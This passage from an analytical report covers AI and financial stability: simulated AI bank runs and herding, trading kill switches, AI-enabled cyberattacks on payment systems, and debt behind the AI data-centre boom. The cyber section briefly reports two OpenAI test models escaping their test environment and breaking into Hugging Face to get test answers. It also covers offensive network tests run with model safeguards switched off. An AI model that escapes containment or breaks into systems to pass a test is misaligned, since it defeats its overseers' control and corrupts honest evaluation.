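The study supports the first step of the argument better than the rest. Dependence on one supplier can cause two different problems. If the supplier has an outage, all its customers lose a service at once. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists reliance on "a small cluster of third-party providers" as an operational risk of this kind. If the supplier's model produces a faulty analysis of some news, its customers may all make the same bad trade. Surveys of who buys from whom can reveal the danger of an outage, but only experiments or trading records can show whether firms would trade alike.

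### Do AI investors run?

Anand and colleagues, who include researchers at the ECB and Germany's central bank, tested two kinds of AI in a simulated mutual fund. Each AI investor chose whether to keep its shares or redeem them for cash. As in the bank-run model, redemptions hurt the investors who stayed. The researchers varied the strength of the economy, which determined how likely the fund was to default.

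Some of the investors used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a running score for each action. These investors all redeemed, even when the economy was strong and they had no good reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

In an invented example, staying in the fund pays $1.20 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, an average of $1.08, while redeeming always pays 80 cents. After each payment, the program moves its score for that action halfway towards the amount received. If a default follows a long run of good results, the score for staying falls from close to 1.20 to about 0.60. That is below the score for redeeming, so the program redeems from then on. Because it no longer stays in the fund, it never receives the payments that would correct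 its score.

Investors that used large language models never redeemed when the economy was strong. In middling conditions, where theory allows either a run or no run, their behaviour was hard to predict. Identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When the researchers gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the models' beliefs became more similar and they took the same action. Such information had no effect on the Q-learning investors.

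This is good evidence that the type of AI matters, but weaker evidence about real funds. A Q-learning program learns by going through many defaults, whereas a firm would normally train its software on past data and switch it off if it kept losing money. The result also implies that making language models more predictable makes them more alike, which helps only if they all keep their money in.

Fu and colleagues got a more alarming result when they simulated a bank run of up to twelve rounds with language models as depositors. Each of the fifteen depositors stated a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator used those probabilities to decide who withdrew. The bank paid from cash first, then by selling assets at a discount. It failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%), although it could have survived if the depositors had stayed. The results varied greatly by model. The bank survived all five runs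 with DeepSeek depositors but failed every run with either of two GPT models, Claude Sonnet or GLM.

The high failure rate partly reflects the design. Fu and colleagues chose the bank's finances so that it would be safe if depositors cooperated but vulnerable if they did not, which resembles the intermediate conditions in the ECB simulation. All fifteen depositors in each trial used the same model, and they could not communicate. Even so, a financially stronger bank, tested with four of the models, survived only three of 20 trials. The experiment had no human depositors, so it cannot show whether people would have done better.

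The failure rate fell from 77% to 26% when the depositors were allowed to form a coalition whose members promised not to withdraw without notice. Early promises mattered most, because depositors who saw that others had committed were less likely to withdraw.

### Do language models herd less than people?

Federal Reserve System economists Hansen and Lee (2026) compared AI with people in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated with AI a 2009 experiment in which 32 financial professionals traded an imaginary asset. The asset started at a price of 50, and news could change its true value to either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could also see what earlier traders had done. Herding means ignoring the signal to follow the crowd.

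Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to four language models. They ran one version in which traders knew there was news and another in which traders were unsure whether there was any. When traders were unsure, herding could be profitable because earlier trades contained information that the price did not fully reflect. The table gives the results for that version, including those from a second test in which the researchers coached the models to maximise profit.

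| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models | Coached language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |

The models avoided herding because they mistakenly ignored the information in earlier trades. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the accuracy of its signal to calculate that the asset was worth 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. The correct values, given the earlier trades, were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way.

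This makes the low rate of herding a poor guide to the future. The coached models earned nearly four times as much on average, so a trading firm has a strong reason to coach its own. In a September 2025 draft of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee described coached models as still reluctant to herd, but the 2026 figure of 47% is hard to reconcile with that description. All four models are also several generations old, and a newer one may work out the value of earlier trades without coaching. Profitable herding can move prices towards their true value faster, but it can also produce sharp moves that reverse when new information arrives.

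The models' decisions were sometimes illogical too. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%.

Later experiments used other games and mostly found that models differ. *Machine Spirits* (2026) placed six AI traders in a market for fifty periods and found that behaviour varied widely between models. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders reproduced many of the biases economists have documented in people. Variety between models is mildly reassuring, though less so if one model dominates, because a market with several kinds of trader is more likely to contain a buyer when others are selling.

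In the one direct comparison, untrained language models herded less than professionals, as sceptics point out. But that does not answer the monoculture argument, which concerns agents that reach the same conclusion without copying each other. In the experiment, each trader had its own signal. If ten traders follow independent signals that are each 70% accurate, all ten trade in the same direction only about 3% of the time. If they all follow the same news report, and it is also 70% accurate, they always trade in the same direction, and 30% of the time they are all wrong. Professionals followed their signals only half the time, so some of them would probably have traded differently even if they had shared a signal. The models' consistency could therefore make a market more fragile when they all rely on the same information.

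*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress, which is when herding would do the most damage.

### Market-wide limits on AI trading

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need a safeguard like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could restrict or halt all trading when malfunctioning AI makes prices plunge (Breeden, 2026). A news report carried by Euronext described the speech as a change of position after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden made no detailed proposal, and said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

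Circuit breakers halt trading when prices fall too far, regardless of who or what is selling. The five-second pause in 2010 is the best evidence for them. US exchanges also halted all share trading four times in March 2020, and the market continued to function. The main objection is that traders can rush to sell before a halt begins, and AI agents could anticipate a halt at least as well as people can. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after it halted trading on two of its first four days.

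A kill switch that stops only AI trading looks harder to justify than general price limits, which avoid two of its problems. First, an exchange would need to know which orders came from AI, and firms would have an incentive to disguise theirs. Second, the switch would stop AI agents from buying as well as selling. If machine learning does account for most share trading, turning it off during a crash could remove most of the buyers, as happened in 2010 when automated traders withdrew.

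Neither measure would stop a bank run. The equivalent for deposits is a freeze on withdrawals, which works in the Diamond–Dybvig model. But a freeze leaves people unable to pay their bills, and the fear of one can cause a run. Barr suggested narrower safeguards, including verified consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do, Now Finance reports. A delay on large transfers by agents could be added to give a bank time to borrow against its loans. In the example above, increasing the sale price from 60 to 80 cents raises the tipping point from 36 withdrawals to 52.

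The Bank of England is also using simulated markets, built with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, to study which features of AI agents cause herding. In a letter to Parliament reported in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), it denied taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

### Gensler's forecast after three years

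No crisis of the kind Gensler described has happened, but his forecast runs until October 2033. If "nearly unavoidable" means a 90% chance over ten years, the yearly risk is about 21%. That is almost six times the historical US rate of banking crises from any cause (3.6% a year, or 31% over ten years). At a constant 21% a year, there was about a 50% chance of no crisis in the first three years, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against the forecast. If that yearly rate is right, the chance of a crisis by October 2033 has fallen from 90% to 80%. The evidence is weaker still because Gensler expected the danger to come towards the end of the decade.

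The forecast also applied only if regulators failed to act, and they have done little about shared models. The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software, but it dealt with conflicts of interest, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. So if no crisis occurs, Gensler cannot claim that regulation prevented it.

The evidence supports a much lower probability than "nearly unavoidable". For the forecast to come true, a few models would have to be widely used to make autonomous decisions, they would have to behave similarly under stress, and the losses would have to be large enough to bring down banks. So far, only the concentration of suppliers is well established. But adoption could change quickly, and the experiments give no reason to assume that agents controlling money would behave more safely than people.

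Gensler suggested that investigators would trace the crisis to one model or data source on which many firms had relied, which makes his forecast easier to test. Counting it as correct should require a US systemic banking crisis by October 2033 and an official investigation that concludes shared AI models caused it or made it much worse. A collapse in AI companies' shares would not be enough. Before then, the most useful evidence would be records of how much money AI agents can move without human approval and how many firms use the same model to make those decisions.

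## Could AI-enabled cyberattacks stop the banking system?

A bank with good loans and calm depositors can still stop working if its computers cannot send payments. Banks rely on incoming payments to make their own, so an outage at one bank can leave others short of cash. No cyberattack has yet caused a systemic banking crisis. But AI models became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026, and the Bank of England now considers cyber risk the most immediate concern that advanced AI raises for financial stability.

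### How an outage at one bank spreads

Large American banks pay each other through Fedwire, a system run by the Federal Reserve that moved an average of $2.8 trillion a day in 2018. In an invented example, Alder Bank and Birch Bank pay each other $10 billion a day, and Birch starts the morning with $12 billion in its account at the Fed. Alder's systems then fail, so it can't send payments, but Fedwire still credits it with whatever other banks send. Birch pays its $10 billion, gets nothing back and has $2 billion left. It had planned to pay Cedar Bank $5 billion that afternoon, and can still do so if it borrows $3 billion from the Fed. If it holds back the payment instead, Cedar is $5 billion short, even though it has no dealings with Alder.

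If Birch had known about the failure at once, it could have limited the damage by stopping payments to Alder and keeping its money. But in the first hours, Birch may not know which banks are healthy, and withholding payments from a healthy bank spreads the damage.

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, then economists at the New York Fed, estimated the size of this effect from real payments in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020). For each day of 2018, they deleted every payment sent by one of the five most active banks and recalculated how much money the other banks would have had that evening. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell far enough below their recent average. On average, only 6% of banks were impaired, but those banks held 38% of the remaining banking assets. The 2022 journal version puts this spillover at 31%. The spillover is so large because the top five banks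 send about half of all payments.

Impaired banks would be unusually short of cash but not necessarily bankrupt, and many could borrow. The total shortfall averaged $122 billion on the first day and grew to $1 trillion if the outage lasted five days. The Fed can create that much money, provided its own systems are running and it can work out which banks need it.

In the simulation, hoarding made little difference to the number of impaired banks, but it stopped payments worth up to 2.5 times daily US GDP. That is less than a tenth of what banks send each other on a normal day, which is dozens of times daily GDP.

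Shared suppliers are a bigger weakness. When the researchers simulated an outage at a technology company serving several large and medium-sized banks, banks holding an average of 60% of assets became impaired. The researchers also found that on 40% of days, there was a group of domestic banks, each with less than $50 billion in assets, whose failure to pay would impair at least one of the largest institutions.

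Depositors might not run in the usual way, because they gain nothing by being first in the queue if the bank cannot pay anyone. The danger is that customers of other banks start to wonder whether theirs has the same fault. Damaged records could be worse than an outage, because the bank would have to reconstruct its customers' true balances before it could safely pay anyone.

### The double coincidence

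Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that even a serious cyberattack is usually just an expensive nuisance. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026), a set of lectures on financial stability, he says an attack becomes systemic when it hits a system already under stress, which he calls a "double coincidence". An attack in October 2008, for example, would have come when officials and banks' crisis teams were fully occupied, and frightened investors would have taken a missed payment as a sign that the bank was bust rather than that its computers were down.

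The argument can be written as a product of two probabilities:

chance of systemic damage in a year = chance that a severe attack succeeds × chance that the system is weak when it does

Suppose a severe attack succeeds in 4% of years, and the financial system is under serious stress for three months in every five years, or 5% of the time. If attacks come at random times, the chance of systemic damage is 4% × 5%, or 0.2% a year.

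Attackers may wait for a period of financial stress, which is easy to see from outside. Danielsson points out that states have the patience to do this. If a three-month period of stress occurs once every 60 months, an attacker who can wait up to a year has a 25% chance of encountering one ((12 + 3) / 60). A state could also try to create the stress, for example by spreading a false report that a bank is failing. The last row of the table assumes that such attempts succeed half the time.

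| Timing of the attack | Severe attack succeeds | System is weak | Systemic damage in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 5% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Attacker waits up to a year | 4% | 25% | 1% | 5% |
| Attacker tries to create stress | 4% | 50% | 2% | 10% |

AI mostly affects the chance that an attack succeeds. Doubling that chance to 8% roughly doubles every result, so about half of the risk would then be attributable to AI. The risk is five times higher if attackers wait for the right moment, so who they are may matter more than how good their tools are. Some attacks may have no human attacker. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. An accident like that would happen at a random time, as in the first row.

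Some evidence suggests that cyberattacks do more damage when markets are already under stress. In *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025), the New York Fed researchers repeated their simulation for 2020, when the pandemic caused panic in financial markets. In late February and early March, losing one of the top five banks would have had about 50% more impact than in the rest of the year. Payments lost to hoarding in March would have been nearly three times their level in other months.

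A 50% increase is much smaller than the difference between a nuisance and a crisis, though, and the simulated spillover was already large on ordinary days in 2018. The double coincidence is therefore better treated as a tendency than a rule. A severe enough attack might do systemic damage on a calm day, and a full estimate would add that chance to the product. The system's vulnerability also began to fall in the second week of March, as the Fed supplied money, so the most dangerous time may be just before a central bank steps in. Danielsson worries that an attack on the payment system itself could prevent emergency money from reaching the banks that need it.

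### Past attacks and outages

Financial firms have lost important systems many times, through attacks, accidents and physical damage.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Software fault at the Bank of New York | The Fed lent the bank more than $20 billion overnight |
| September 2001 | Terrorist attacks damaged banks' offices and communications in Manhattan | Payments between banks backed up, and the Fed lent about $45 billion the next day |
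| February 2016 | Fraudulent payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank | More than $100 million left its account in New York |
| March 2020 | Ransomware at Finastra, a supplier of payment services | Some customers lost access when Finastra disconnected its servers |
| January 2023 | Attack on ION, a supplier of trading software | Some firms could not process derivatives trades normally |
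| November 2023 | Ransomware at the US brokerage arm of the Chinese bank ICBC | The brokerage struggled to settle trades in US government bonds |
| July 2024 | Faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million computers crashed, including some at banks |
| July 2024 | Ransomware at C-Edge, a supplier to small Indian banks | About 300 banks lost access to retail payment networks for roughly a day |

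None of these became a systemic crisis, and as of January 2025, Eisenbach and colleagues knew of no cyberattack that had. The economists Kotidis and Schreft studied how banks coped with a real attack that disabled an American technology supplier for several days. The supplier's customers sent fewer payments, which left other banks short of funds, as in the simulation. But those banks used spare reserves or borrowed, and the disruption did not spread further.

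The attack on Finastra was nearly a double coincidence. It happened on 20 March 2020, in the middle of the pandemic panic, but caused no crisis. The Fed had already supplied banks with large amounts of money, and only some of Finastra's customers lost service. The case suggests that a small shock can cause no crisis even at a terrible time, although Danielsson holds that the state of the system matters more than the size of the shock.

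No cyberattack caused a banking crisis in the 30 years from 1996 to 2025, so Laplace's rule gives a rough base rate of 1/32, or 3% a year, for one doing so somewhere in the world. That is 15% over five years, and far less for any one country. The estimate could be too high, because the rule never gives zero, or too low, because most past attackers wanted money. A criminal gang holding a bank to ransom needs the bank to be able to pay, but a hostile state might want it to collapse.

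### What changed in 2026

In April, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network built by the British government's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in three of ten attempts against the network, which was weakly defended. Financial regulators were more concerned about how many software flaws such models could find. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which banks and their suppliers use widely, and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers.

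The same month, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury told British financial firms to prepare to fix more flaws more quickly, check their suppliers and practise recovering from an attack. A group of banks and officials that plans for disruptions also met in May and issued guidance in June. The International Monetary Fund warned in May that AI-enabled attacks could spread through suppliers and software that many firms share.

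In July, the Bank of England described three indicative scenarios. In the best case, defenders stay ahead of attackers and the main problem is the strain of constant repairs. In the middle case, large banks protect themselves, but a failure at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, disrupts many firms at once. In the worst case, unfixed flaws pile up, attackers exploit the same ones at several firms, and disruption spreads through payments and trading. By the end of August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, had told G20 finance ministers that firms should prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026).

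One reason for caution in July, that models had beaten only small networks with weak defences, no longer applies. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026).

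The test conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching. A large bank has people and software looking for intruders, and the test did not measure how often they would catch one. An attacker who breaks into a major bank's network may still fail to stop its payments for a day, because the bank can switch to backup systems. The chance of a severe attack has probably risen, but by much less than the models' success rate, which went from zero to 100%.

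Evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion, though it has changed quickly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software companies were issuing fixes at a record rate, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of these attacks exploited a new kind of weakness. So far, AI has made familiar attacks cheaper and faster, which threatens neglected systems more than well-run ones.

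### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies argued in an August letter that defenders have a "window" to fix old flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The maker of the Firefox browser, for example, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

Sceptics argue that a defender has to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a payment supplier has ten serious flaws, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding and using each one before the supplier fixes it. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The next table shows what happens if AI raises the attacker's chance per flaw to 20%, helps the supplier fix eight of the ten flaws in advance, or does both.

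| Who uses AI | Flaws left | Chance per flaw | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| Supplier only | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| Attacker only | 10 | 20% | 89% |
| Both | 2 | 20% | 36% |

With these numbers, the two effects nearly cancel out once both sides have AI, but the order matters a great deal. A supplier that acts first faces a 10% risk until attackers catch up, when the risk returns to 36%. One that never acts ends up at 89%. Industry averages are therefore a poor guide, because banks that use the same slow supplier all share its risk.

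The Bank of England cites evidence that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by four to eight months, and their safeguards are often easy to remove. If that lag holds, a downloadable model could match the December result between about April and August 2027. The AI Security Institute cautions that past lags do not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

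Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A bank has to confirm that a flaw is real, find every system it affects, and test the repair before installing it. Rushing is dangerous, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in 2024. The Bank of England expects faster repairs to cause more errors and outages in all three of its scenarios, so AI could cause disruption even if defenders keep attackers out. Banks can postpone risky changes during a market panic, but that leaves known flaws open when a patient attacker would most like to use them.

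Over the next year or two, attackers will probably have the advantage against small banks and neglected suppliers, but large banks with early access to the best models may well become safer.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Banks use cryptography to keep payment orders secret and to prove who sent them, and fixing individual software flaws does not help if the underlying mathematics is weak. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses were more serious than the results Anthropic published in July, which affected no system in use.

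The companies said the new weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Governments had already chosen those standards to protect against future quantum computers.

A practical attack on widely used cryptography would be unusually bad because many banks could be unable to trust their payment orders at the same time, even banks with no supplier in common. They might have to stop making payments until they could verify orders another way, and the Fed could not solve that problem by lending them money.

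No AI-enabled cyberattack has stopped the banking system. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled markets in the week before the statement, but falling prices alone are not an institutional shock. How long the danger stays remote depends on how soon somebody else finds the same weaknesses. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

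Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Banks will find it harder to move that soon. In July, the Bank of England still described the move as a task for multi-year investment plans, though it advised firms to be ready to speed it up. It also warned that a bank is only as safe as the suppliers its important services depend on. A bank that finishes early may therefore still have to wait for its suppliers.

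## Could the end of the AI investment boom cause a financial crisis?

AI could help cause a financial crisis even if every AI system worked as intended. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and investors have paid high prices for their shares. If the data centres earn less than investors expect, losses could reach lenders and borrowers who have never used an AI model.

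### Spending, borrowing and share prices

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the five largest builders of data centres, will spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. This estimate comes from the *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank and research centre for the world's central banks. The companies used to pay for most of this investment from their own cash flow. According to the Bank of England, AI companies' spending outgrew their cash flow in 2025, and they have relied much more on borrowing since.

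The debt figures in the table below come from the Federal Reserve's financial stability report of November 2026, and the other figures come from the Bank of England's July report.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued to build advanced computing infrastructure | $130 billion in 2023 | Over $680 billion by October 2026 |
| Share of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies | Under 6% in 2023 | About 31% in 2026 |
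| AI companies' share of the S&P 500's value | About a quarter in 2022 | About half in June 2026 |
| Forecast of the five companies' spending in 2028 | Under $600 billion (December 2025) | Over $1 trillion (mid-2026) |

The S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's shares, so its AI companies alone account for roughly a quarter.

The Fed puts outstanding public debt for computing infrastructure at more than $1.1 trillion. Private loans are harder to count. The total may exceed $3 trillion with guarantees and leases that have not yet begun, according to *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, an account of the Fed's report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

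### How a spending cut would reach a bank

The large technology companies could probably survive a slump, because most have low debts and high credit ratings. The BIS is more worried about their suppliers, especially the engineering and construction firms that build data centres, because these firms have weaker finances.

In an invented example, Larch, a technology company, cuts its data-centre budget by 40% because its AI services earn less than it expected. Wren, a construction firm, gets 80% of its revenue from Larch, so its revenue falls by 32%. Wren can no longer pay the interest on its loan from Heron, a private credit fund. These funds lend investors' money directly to companies, and many also borrow from banks. Heron has lent $10 billion, half of it from its investors and half borrowed from Sedge Bank.

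The BIS reports that direct lending funds, the main kind of private credit fund, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. If Heron is typical, it has $1.5 billion of these loans. If half of them default and Heron recovers 40% of what those borrowers owe, it loses $450 million, which is 4.5% of its portfolio and 9% of its investors' money. Heron's investors take the first losses, so Sedge Bank would lose money only if Heron's portfolio lost more than half its value.

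The direct losses are therefore unlikely to bring down a bank. The greater danger is how investors and banks react to them. Heron's investors ask for their money back, and Sedge Bank, unsure which other loans are bad, refuses to lend Heron any more. Heron stops making new loans, so a furniture maker with no connection to AI can't renew its loan and closes. If enough funds behave like Heron, many small and medium-sized companies lose their lenders at once, and banks lose money on ordinary loans as unemployment rises.

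In the first half of 2026, some direct lending funds were already selling assets to repay retail investors, although their contracts did not oblige them to. Zhang Tao, the BIS's representative for Asia and the Pacific, warned that a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*).

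The 15% figure covers the whole information technology sector, not only AI companies. Many of these borrowers are software companies, which AI threatens most when it works well. They might gain from a slump in AI, so the loans would probably not all go bad together. A scenario by the research firm Citrini describes the opposite danger, that AI succeeds too fast and ruins other businesses and their lenders.

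Circular financing makes the losses harder to predict. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. The Fed says that under these arrangements, large companies with plenty of cash may absorb losses that would otherwise fall on lenders, but it warns that those companies could lose far more than their balance sheets show.

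Falling share prices could do damage even if no borrower defaults. Households that feel poorer spend less, and American households now hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the dot-com boom. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell. For example, a fund that promises twice the market's daily return holds $200 of shares for every $100 of its investors' money. If shares fall by 10%, it has $180 of shares and still owes $100, which leaves its investors with $80. To hold twice that amount again, it has to sell $20 of shares that day, while prices are already falling. Such funds have only about $200 billion in the United States, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded share funds. Hedge funds may matter more, because their borrowing from brokers to buy shares grew by about 40% in the year to mid-2026. They also hold government bonds, which they might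 sell to cover their losses.

### What central banks have warned

Central banks became more worried as borrowing grew. In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) said that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". By June, the BIS was comparing the boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the railway mania of the 1840s, the late 1920s and the dot-com boom. In all four, investors put more money into a real technological advance than it could return, and a recession followed.

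The BIS also argued that competition encourages companies to overspend. A company that believes only a few will dominate the market has a reason to outspend its rivals. In the BIS's model, higher spending reduces the sector's total gain and can turn it into a loss if AI disappoints.

Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the ECB, said on 16 November that the danger had spread from expensive shares to debt (Colliander, *ECB varnar*, 2026). The ECB expects the big American technology companies to invest $5.5 trillion by 2030, and Vujčić warned that their borrowing might compete with governments' and raise interest rates for both. Relative to the US economy, new share sales are also on course to exceed their dot-com peak, and such peaks have often coincided with the top of the market. Anthropic alone planned to raise up to $64.4 billion that week (The Brussels Times, *The rush towards AI could prove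 costly for investors, ECB warns*, 2026).

The Bank of England views share sales more favourably, because companies do not have to repay money they raise from shareholders. The two views can both be right, since a rush by companies to sell shares may be a sign that prices are too high, but the resulting losses would fall on shareholders, who can bear them better than lenders with little capital.

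Officials are less worried about banks than about other lenders. In its November review, the ECB judged that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their close links with investment funds and other non-banks.

The Bank of England produced the most detailed scenario. US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest companies pay over governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2%, with more expensive credit causing about half of that fall and lower share prices 36%. Because British banks had already passed stress tests covering an economic shock of this size, the Bank thought a fall in shares alone was unlikely to threaten British financial stability directly. That conclusion depends partly on government bond markets continuing to work well, as they do in the scenario.

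None of these institutions gives a probability of a crisis. ECB researchers came closest in August, when they warned that a correction was likely, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB warns that AI boom could lead to global stock market crash* (2026). They gave no figure for how likely, and a correction in share prices can happen without a banking crisis.

### Why 2008 was worse than 2000

Share prices fell by similar amounts in the two most recent American busts, but the consequences for banks were very different.

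| | Dot-com bust | Housing crash |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% (2000–02) | 57% (2007–09) |
| US banks that failed | 15 in 2001 and 2002 | 297 in 2009 and 2010 |
| Peak unemployment | 6.3% | 10% |
| Systemic banking crisis | No | Yes |

The main reason is who bore the losses. If a saver owns $100 of shares outright and they halve in value, the saver loses $50 but owes nothing. A bank that holds $100 of mortgages may have put in $4 of its own capital and borrowed $96. If the mortgages lose 5% of their value, the bank can't repay everyone, and its lenders have good reason to withdraw their money before others do.

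But debt alone does not cause a banking crisis. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cable, and many went bankrupt. WorldCom's failure in July 2002 was the largest US bankruptcy until then. Lenders lost a lot of money, but the banking system survived because the losses were spread widely and most banks had enough capital to absorb their share. The Fed now compares data-centre investment with the telecoms boom and expects it to exceed the boom's pace soon.

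AI debt is still smaller than the debts behind the 2008 crisis. Subprime mortgages, which set it off, came to about $1.3 trillion in 2007, or 9% of US GDP. The $1.1 trillion of public AI debt is between 3% and 4% of today's GDP, and companies with good credit ratings owe most of it. If a third of it defaulted and lenders recovered 40% of that third, they would lose $220 billion. In April 2009, the International Monetary Fund estimated losses on American loans and securities at $2.7 trillion.

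This kind of calculation has been badly wrong before. In July 2007, Ben Bernanke cited estimates that subprime losses would be $50 billion to $100 billion. The final losses were much larger because house prices kept falling, frightened lenders also withdrew from sound borrowers, and the recession turned good loans bad. A calculation based only on AI loans could underestimate losses for the same reasons.

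American banks are better prepared this time, with capital close to record levels. Much of the AI debt also has a term of more than ten years, so those lenders can't demand early repayment in a panic. But a longer term raises the risk that the data centre will become obsolete before the borrower repays the loan.

A bust in 2026 would therefore probably look more like 2000 than 2008. But if borrowing keeps growing, a bust in 2028 could be more dangerous than one now, even if share prices fell by the same amount. The Bank of England cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that more than half of the outside money for data centres from 2026 to 2028 could come from debt.

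### Two sell-offs that did not spread

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. DeepSeek reported spending only about $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of R1's base model. Investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many expensive chips. On 27 January, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by 17%, which reduced the company's market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company until then.

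The S&P 500 fell by only 1.5% that day, and the Dow Jones index rose. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day. Shareholders lost money, but the fall did not lead to credit losses, because the technology companies went on to increase their budgets, and Nvidia's suppliers and customers kept their revenue.

The DeepSeek episode is good evidence that AI shares can fall sharply without causing a crisis. It is weaker evidence about a fall today, because most of the borrowing came later. The ECB now lists competition from cheaper AI models as a threat to the earnings investors expect, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

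AI shares fell again in November 2026, in what *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (Choe, 2026) calls a "brutal sell-off". They had made up part of the loss by 1 December, but then fell again. On Friday 4 December, the S&P 500 lost 1.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4%* (2026). The Dow fell by only 0.7%, which suggests that, as in January 2025, investors were mostly leaving AI shares rather than the whole stock market.

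Interest rates are a bigger concern now than in 2025. The US government was paying 5.08% to borrow for ten years on 2 December, and traders expected the Fed to raise its rate the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Oil prices were rising after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, whose closure earlier in the year had already pushed up inflation. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive for AI companies, so a rate rise meant to control oil-driven inflation could end the boom even if AI meets investors' expectations.

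### Could the spending pay for itself?

Optimists argue that demand for AI is growing fast enough to justify the data centres. EconoTimes reports that sales at Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power, rose by 39% in a year to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AI systems are also improving faster. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, first estimated that the length of software tasks leading models can complete was doubling every seven months, and later revised this to about every four months, according to the Bank of England.

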